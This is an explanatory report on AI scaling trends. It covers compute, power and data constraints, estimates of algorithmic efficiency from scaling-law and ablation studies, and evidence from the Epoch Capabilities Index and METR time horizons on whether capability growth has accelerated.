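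Chip production is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. If the compute used in the largest run grows 5x a year and its length grows 1.4x a year, its share of new chips must grow about 1.4x a year. That share has some room to grow, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. But user demand also seems to be growing much faster than supply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the shortage in 2025 was in memory and in packaging, the step that joins memory and processors in one unit.

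Electrical power also constrains frontier training runs, but the amount they need only about doubles each year. That is far slower than the growth in computing, because chips have become more efficient and runs longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while its computing capacity rose about 17-fold. If a frontier run uses a one-gigawatt site in 2026, the doubling trend implies that one in 2030 would need 16 gigawatts. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build.

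Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. Training compute can therefore grow 5x a year only if runs also get longer or use several sites. A forum essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, derives a similar rate, 3.55x a year between 2022 and 2026, from the number of chips in leading training systems. Multiplying that by 1.4 for longer runs gives 5x a year.

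But training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI calculates that training for more than about nine months isn't worthwhile, and expects frontier models to reach this limit around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). Growth in training compute would then fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x unless developers added chips faster.

Data may also run short. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and will hold 50% more by 2030. Pictures, sound and video could triple the data available. If developers divide extra computing equally between larger models and more data, increasing training compute 5x a year requires 2.2 times as much data each year. Tripling the supply would then sustain that growth for about 16 months.

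### Can growth continue to 2030?

The same study argues that chip production will allow it. It projects enough chips for a 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run in 2030, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. If training compute grows 4x a year from GPT-4's level, it will reach about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030, well below the central projection. At 5x a year, it will reach 1.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP, slightly above the projection.

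Even with enough chips for a run of that size, investors might not pay for it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars will wait to see what each generation of products earns before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to complete, so each wait is longer than the last. This would slow compute growth well before any physical limit did, though a surge in revenue could weaken the effect by making investors more confident.

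### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

If computing also drives the discovery of better algorithms, a slowdown in computing growth slows AI progress both directly and by delaying those discoveries. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect. It measures progress by the time horizon, which the research organisation METR developed for software tasks. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

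In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to the idea production function, with computing for experiments as the only research input. After the steady state sets in, this gives

g_Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g_C

Here g_Y is the growth rate of the time horizon, g_C is the growth rate of computing for research and training, and γ (gamma) is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. The 1 in brackets represents the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β represents the effect of better algorithms. If γ and λ/β are constant, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

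Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The algorithms are nearly the same within each family. A common value of γ accounted for 91% of the variation in time horizons, or 95% after they corrected for how efficiently developers had split compute between model size and data. They estimated γ at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models.

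They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which computing grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. An AI system with a time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the system has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them must happen after the slowdown. If the gains from computing level off, the delays are even longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

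These dates depend on the assumption that only computing for experiments limits algorithmic progress. If human researchers are added as a second input and hiring continues at its past pace, halving computing growth lowers time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that replaced researchers could change the result much more, but the model excludes that possibility by assumption.

The historical evidence can't confirm the proportional rule either, because computing rose steadily alongside other inputs between 2019 and 2025, as it did in chess. The comparison within model families tests only the effect of larger training runs, not whether more experiments lead to better algorithms. A better test would be a period in which computing growth slowed but hiring did not, or one in which time horizons grew faster while computing kept growing at its old pace. The proportional rule does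 not allow the second case.

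## Language models: what computing buys and what better algorithms add

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. More training compute improves these predictions at a known rate, with diminishing returns. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same performance with less compute, and estimates of this gain range from about 1.6x to 60x a year. Researchers also disagree about how much the gain depends on growth in computing, because some of the most important improvements save far more compute in large models than in small ones.

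### Scaling laws

The usual measure of a language model's error is its loss, the average of −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.9 means this probability was typically e^(−2.9), or 5.5%.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published formulas that predict the loss from a model's size, the amount of training text and the training compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised them in 2022. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from Hoffmann's version, which in slightly different letters is

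loss = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of training tokens. The constants a, b, p and q come from experiments. E is the irreducible loss, the error that even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited training text.

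Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute C is about 6ND. With a fixed budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. If the developer always chooses the best split, both error terms shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, and the formula becomes

loss = E + c/C^s, where s = pq/(p + q)

Hoffmann and colleagues found an s of 0.154. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093 from smaller models and different text, with an irreducible loss of 1.9. The table shows how the excess loss, the part above E, changes in a model that starts with an excess of 1.

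| Training compute | Excess loss, s = 0.093 | Excess loss, s = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10x | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 100x | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 1,000x | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Ten times the compute removes 19% of the excess loss at the lower exponent and 30% at the higher one. Each further tenfold increase removes the same percentage of what remains. At the lower exponent (s = 0.093), with E = 1.9, three successive tenfold increases reduce total loss from 2.90 to 2.71, 2.55 and 2.43, and raise the typical probability of the correct token from 5.5% to 6.7%, 7.8% and 8.8%. Unlimited compute would raise that probability only to 15%. Halving the excess loss takes 90 times the compute at the higher exponent and about 1,700 times at the lower one.

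If training compute grows 5x a year, the excess loss falls by 14% or 22% every year. These rates are constant, so under this formula progress accelerates only if compute's growth rate rises.

The two sets of laws differ in how to divide a growing computing budget between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to increase the training text more slowly than the model's size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models, an incomplete count of parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The error made little difference in small models but much more in large ones.

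### Predicting benchmark scores

Benchmarks measure what a model can do more directly than loss does, but their scores are harder to predict. As training compute rises, a benchmark score usually stays low at first, then climbs, and finally flattens near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites David Owen's 2024 work for this S-shaped pattern and for the difficulty of forecasting a score before the steep part begins.

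To get around the S-curves, they combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units. The method uses no information about training compute, yet capability on this scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Among models with the same algorithms and data, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. For comparison, GPT-5 is 1.05 points ahead of GPT-4.

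*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examines how much of a model's performance depends on its developer's private methods. It attributes 80–90% of the differences among frontier models, those with the highest scores on a test called MMLU-Pro, to training compute. Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold in these data, so it could explain far more of the differences than any other factor. Across models in general, company-specific effects account for 14–18% of the differences. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, an advantage equivalent to two and a half to three years of growth in the largest training runs.

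Cunningham and colleagues find that, across models, the ECI rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. As with the chess records, some of that gain probably comes from algorithms and data that improved at the same time.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Training compute can also be a misleading way to compare two particular models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Transformer reported that many people found it disappointing. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho puts GPT-5's training compute at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of Grok 4's.

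Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. Closing that gap by scaling alone would take about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute. This estimate ranges from 16 to 106 times, depending on which family of models is used to estimate how much extra compute raises the score.

GPT-5's advantage comes partly from training it to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning methods improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as using roughly 10x more training compute would have. Reasoning models also need more computing power to answer each question, which isn't counted in training compute.

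Developers can also save compute in ways that the usual count misses. In distillation, they train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a reasoning model released before GPT-5, from GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-4.5's large but disappointing training run still contributed to later progress.

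Comparing two models is a poor way to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as a month of algorithmic progress would imply an implausible 244-million-fold gain in a year.

### How to measure algorithmic efficiency

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. The result depends heavily on the level chosen. In image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easier target would have made algorithms look less important, because early designs could reach it with a little more compute. With a harder target, almost all of the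 progress would be attributed to algorithms, because early designs might need an impossible amount of compute to reach it.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* instead uses a statistical model that multiplies N and D in Hoffmann's formula by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year. A model from 2023 therefore counts as larger and trained on more data than an identical one from 2015. The growth rates that best fit the data imply that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency thus rises about 2.7x a year, which most later work rounds to 3x.

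The model assumes a constant growth rate, so a good fit can't show whether algorithmic progress sped up. It also assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this second assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate.

Ho and colleagues measured how capability rises with compute in three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same generation share their algorithms and data, so compute explains the differences in their capability. They then subtracted the effect of compute from progress at the frontier and counted the rest as algorithmic progress. Frontier capability rose about 0.55 points a year. Better algorithms contributed about 0.30 of that, equivalent to needing 6x less compute each year to reach the same capability. But the estimate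 is 4x with the Llama 2 models and 20x with Llama 3.1, and three generations are too few to resolve the difference. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

Estimates are higher for catching up with an existing level of performance. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, compared the most compute-efficient models of 2023–2025 and found gains of 16x to 60x a year. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because developers can train models on the output of stronger ones and may tune them to well-known benchmarks. Rapid catch-up therefore doesn't imply equally fast progress at the frontier.

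A third approach is to train old and new designs from scratch and compare them. Gundlach and colleagues did this for network designs, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did it for both network designs and training texts. The table lists all of these estimates.

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | Experiments | 1.57x | 1.49–1.65x |
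| Gundlach and colleagues | Main training run, 2012–2023 | Experiments, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1x | not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Main training run, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 2.7x | 1.8–6.3x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly the main training run | Statistical model | 3.5x | 2–40x |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models | Capability scores, Llama models | 6x | 1–50x |
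| Epoch AI | All training | Judgement based on earlier estimates | 10x | 2–50x |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | Line through the most efficient models | 16–60x | 2–200x |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because those for Epoch AI and MIRI cover 80% of what the researchers consider likely, while the one for Patel and Han is a single standard deviation. Epoch AI also lists a wider interval of 1.5–64x for *Algorithmic progress in language models*, based on newer data, and gives 3x instead of 3.5x for Whitfill and colleagues. The 10x figure is Anson Ho's personal best guess, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as Ho (2026). He warns that it might change from day to day.

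The open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from such comparisons that better algorithms add a gain of 2–5x a year.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year and doubles about every three months. If efficiency instead grows 10x a year, effective compute grows 50x a year and doubles about every two months. Growth is exponential in both cases, so even the large disagreement about efficiency changes only the growth rate.

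The multiplication is valid only if nobody counts the same improvement twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, suggests that company estimates do so. Suppose a company buys more chips, and utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because data moves too slowly between them. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%, and the company records a 1.5x gain in efficiency. But an estimate of its training compute based on the number of chips and normal utilisation already includes that gain. The essay offers this double counting as one explanation for the estimate of about 4x a year that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave in 2025.

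Large efficiency gains are also hard to find in the models' designs. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but Epoch AI points out that the two models' algorithms don't look that different.

### Removing improvements one at a time

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain using ablation experiments, in which they replaced one part of a modern system with its older version and measured how much more compute the system needed to reach the same loss.

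Their modern system was a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. They varied its activation functions, which shape the signal inside the network, and how it tracks word order. They also varied the learning-rate schedule, the normalisation that keeps signals in a stable range, and the optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters. Most changes saved less than half the compute.

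The older baseline was an LSTM, a kind of network that reads text one token at a time and was common before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Going from the LSTM to a modern Transformer with all the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

The experiments left out some improvements, so the researchers took estimates of these from other work. Better training data may have saved up to 3x and better division of text into tokens about 1.6x. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, may have saved about 2x. Multiplied by the 7.9x, these give a total gain of about 76-fold, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

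The researchers then repeated the comparison at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. A Transformer without the improvements made after 2017 improved with scale almost exactly as fast as a modern one, so those improvements reduce the compute needed by about the same percentage at every size.

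Extending these lines to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives most of the missing gain. The last column of the table shows each change's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 16% |
| Other improvements in the model | 2.6x | 12% |
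| All together | about 3,360x | 100% |

Better data and untested improvements might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain since 2012 would be only about 20-fold, or 1.3x a year, which is slower than Moore's law.

### Efficiency gains that need more compute

The gap between the two designs grows because their scaling laws have different exponents. If the Transformer's excess loss falls as 1/C^s and the LSTM's as 1/C^r, with s greater than r, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(s/r) to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's advantage, the ratio of the two amounts, therefore grows in proportion to C^(s/r − 1). If the exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale.

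Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM grows about 63% a year when training compute grows 4.1x a year. The advantage is thus proportional to C^0.35, where C is training compute, so every tenfold increase in compute raises it 2.2-fold, even without new algorithms.

In this case, extra compute and better algorithms make each other more valuable. Effective compute measured against an LSTM is proportional to C^1.35, so it grows about 6.7x a year when compute grows 4.1x. That is still exponential growth, because the exponent stays the same. Super-exponential growth would require a series of inventions, each making the curve steeper than the last. The experiments found one such invention between 2012 and 2023, the Transformer. Chinchilla scaling also helps large models more, but developers can make that correction only once.

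By the same arithmetic, if compute grew 2x a year instead of 4.1x, the advantage over an LSTM would grow 27% a year instead of 63%, and with constant compute it wouldn't grow at all. This slowdown would add to the one that Whitfill and colleagues modelled, in which less compute for experiments delays the discovery of better algorithms. Some discoveries may also require large training runs, because an idea that matters at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

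A steady rise in measured efficiency therefore doesn't prove that research keeps producing new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute. Their efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but is always twice as high when measured against an ordinary Transformer. If part of the gain comes from scaling old ideas, dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort overstates the returns to research.

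### Is the Transformer's advantage really that large?

The 3,360-fold figure rests on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions concern models of up to 10²³ FLOP. Over that range, a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the estimated gain. An earlier version of the study put the gain at more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, several times the revised figure, which is for a slightly smaller scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the explained gain, so their share is better established than the total.

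The LSTM baseline may also be too weak, because developers spent years finding the best settings for large Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for one older optimiser that researchers had long considered unsuitable for Transformers.

### Better data

Better training data, which the ablation experiments didn't test, could also explain the missing gain. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, though he sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Developers now filter web pages carefully, pay experts to write examples and use existing models to generate text.

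Patel and Han tested this with public model designs and text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Compared with 2019, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newest design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using both made it about 15 times as efficient over six years, a gain of 1.57x a year. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44-fold, so improvements overlap here too.

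These results are for small models, which may benefit more from careful selection of text because they can learn less. Large models need so much text that strict filtering would leave too little. In addition, most of the collections in the experiment were selected from the same web archive, and selection can improve a fixed archive only to a limited extent.

In Patel and Han's view, research on model design contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible, because it kept them from breaking down, running out of memory or becoming too slow. A comparison of small models can't detect this contribution. This is another way algorithms and computing depend on each other, but it adds nothing to measured efficiency.

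### Progress at a fixed scale

The cost of matching GPT-2 shows how much efficiency can improve without larger models. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's small project nanochat reached the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of the savings came from switching from LSTMs to Transformers.

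*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a rough breakdown: 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from better data, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from software that uses the chips more fully. Only the better data and learning algorithms reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold, or about 1.7x a year, which is close to the 1.57x from Patel and Han's experiments. If these rates hold for larger models, algorithmic efficiency would keep growing by more than half each year even if training compute stayed constant. That growth would be much slower than the 3x to 10x from other methods at the frontier, but the 10x estimate includes gains from training models to reason, which the small-scale figures exclude.

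Those gains are the hardest to explain by scale. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely cause. GPT-5 fits this explanation, since it beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithms favoured large models but ask what would happen if computing stopped growing. In their extreme example of the pessimistic case, capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² until compute grows again.

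They also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected large models. With compute growing several times a year, developers had little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed budget. They would have a strong reason to look if compute stopped growing, and university laboratories with small budgets already do so to some extent. The experiments on LSTMs and Transformers can't rule this out, because they test only algorithms that people developed while compute was growing fast.

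## Capability scores and task lengths since 2023: has progress sped up?

Two public measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, track what AI models can do, rather than inputs such as training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. In Epoch AI's tests, two straight-line trends predict the data best, a slow one for older models and a faster one for models that reason at length before answering. The tests can't rule out a curve that keeps bending upwards, and people who study the data disagree about whether progress sped up again with the models released in 2026.

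### What a point on the index means

The ECI gives each model one number for its ability and each benchmark two numbers, one for its difficulty and one for how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the sharpness. Epoch AI picks the values that best reproduce the known scores. It sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

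If a gain of 10 points on the ECI takes a model from 20% to 50% on some benchmark, another 10 points take it to 80%, and the next 10 only to 94%. The benchmark score flattens, but the odds of success (right answers divided by wrong ones) grow fourfold each time. If ECI scores rise in a straight line over time, the odds on any given benchmark grow exponentially, and if the line bends upward, they grow faster than that. Since using odds is a convention, a change in the line's slope is more informative than its straightness.

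On Epoch AI's scale, the best models scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express the abilities of AI systems in terms of human work. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation hires skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve for the probability of success:

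p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which its probability of success is one half), and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This β is unrelated to the one in the idea production function. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than h. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, it is 71 minutes.

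A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on them. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person. The people METR hires start with little background knowledge of the task, so someone who works on similar problems every day might need much less time.

A straight line on METR's logarithmic chart means that task length in hours is growing exponentially. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months.

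### Three doubling times from one record

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The table shows some of these results and adds two later models. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
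|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
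| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The speed of the trend depends on the start date of the trend line. The next table compares METR's doubling times on its old and new task sets, with confidence intervals where METR gives them.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
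|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9x |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

If horizons had grown exponentially at a single rate, the starting year would make no difference apart from noise. But it changes the yearly growth factor almost fivefold. One reason is that horizons barely grew for a while after GPT-4, whose two versions were released eight months apart but had nearly the same horizon. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached only about 5 minutes on the new tasks. A line that starts in 2023 includes this flat stretch, while one that starts in 2024 omits most of it and begins from a low point.

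The choice of tasks also affects how steep the line is. The new set steepened it by lowering the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. The figure for 2019 hardly moved, partly because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In a separate note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper. That is a doubling about every three and a half months, so the recent pace doesn't depend on starting the line in 2024.

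### The top of the scale

In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had penalised steep curves, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest, so it exaggerated progress. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The January figures above predate it, but the one for Opus 4.6 includes it. The mistake can't explain the faster trend, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling and horizons doubled more than six times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

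Other choices change the estimate for Opus 4.6 more. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. With the standard curve, better performance can also lower a model's 50% horizon. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, METR's method would have put its 50% horizon at 9 hours instead of 12, because the curve could have fallen more steeply, though its 80% horizon would have almost doubled.

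Errors in the human times probably inflate the longest horizons too. METR has measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the others. About 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and the longest estimates tend to be too long. METR tentatively calculates that correcting for this would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

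Most of these changes would lower the newest 50% horizons more than the older ones and flatten the recent part of the curve. Lee also suggests that the latest apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact. But cutting Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7 removes only three quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress at a doubling every four months. That is enough to hide or create a bend in the curve within 2026, but not to erase the faster growth since 2024.

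No task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. From Mythos Preview on, the set could no longer show whether the growth rate was changing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's replacement, which adds tasks that would take people much longer and tasks that are more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially.

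### Eight curves and four measures

A more flexible curve can always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, so a good fit is weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead tested how well different curves predicted the performance of later models. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured the error in its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

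Epoch AI compared how well eight curves fit four measures. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, and one consisted of two independent straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning tasks.

The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the pair of straight lines predicted them best overall. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was about two to three times as steep. But several accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well. Epoch AI found that leaving out a single observation, or a tenth of the daily data, could often change which option predicted best. The study therefore provides good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence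 for any particular shape.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for such conditions. The result is consistent with an acceleration caused by particular training methods. An acceleration may also have gone undetected, because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

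METR reached a different result in its 2025 paper, where an exponential fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. The data ended before most reasoning models came out. The result is evidence against hyperbolic growth over the whole period, but not against a change in the exponential growth rate in 2024.

The timing of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the ECI placed it in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Reasoning models could still explain the change, because a date estimated from a few record-setting models could be off by several months. But the April date leaves room for other causes, such as better training data.

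### Why reasoning models may have changed the slope

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers train it to do this well with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

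Such models use extra computing on each question to work through the problem for longer, try another approach or check a result. A developer can therefore get better answers without a larger training run, and performance rises as soon as the method works.

The slope can also rise for a few years if the new method starts from a small base. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget that grows 5x a year. If its share also grows 5x a year, the computing used for it grows 25x a year. After just under three years, it would take up the whole budget and could then grow only 5x a year. The computing used to run a model has a similar limit, because few customers will pay more for an answer from a model than for the same answer from a person. Progress would then slow unless developers had found something else to scale.

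*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. The best ones, such as GPT-5.5, correctly answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. This time horizon had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two horizons aren't directly comparable, but the slower growth suggests that written reasoning accounts for much of the recent fast growth in METR's horizon.

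*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that, without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models, especially on puzzles that require several steps in sequence. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. These scores are too close to the maximum to estimate its time horizon precisely. A larger share of the ability may now come from the model itself rather than from written reasoning, and the old yearly doubling may no longer hold.

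### Two slopes or one bending curve

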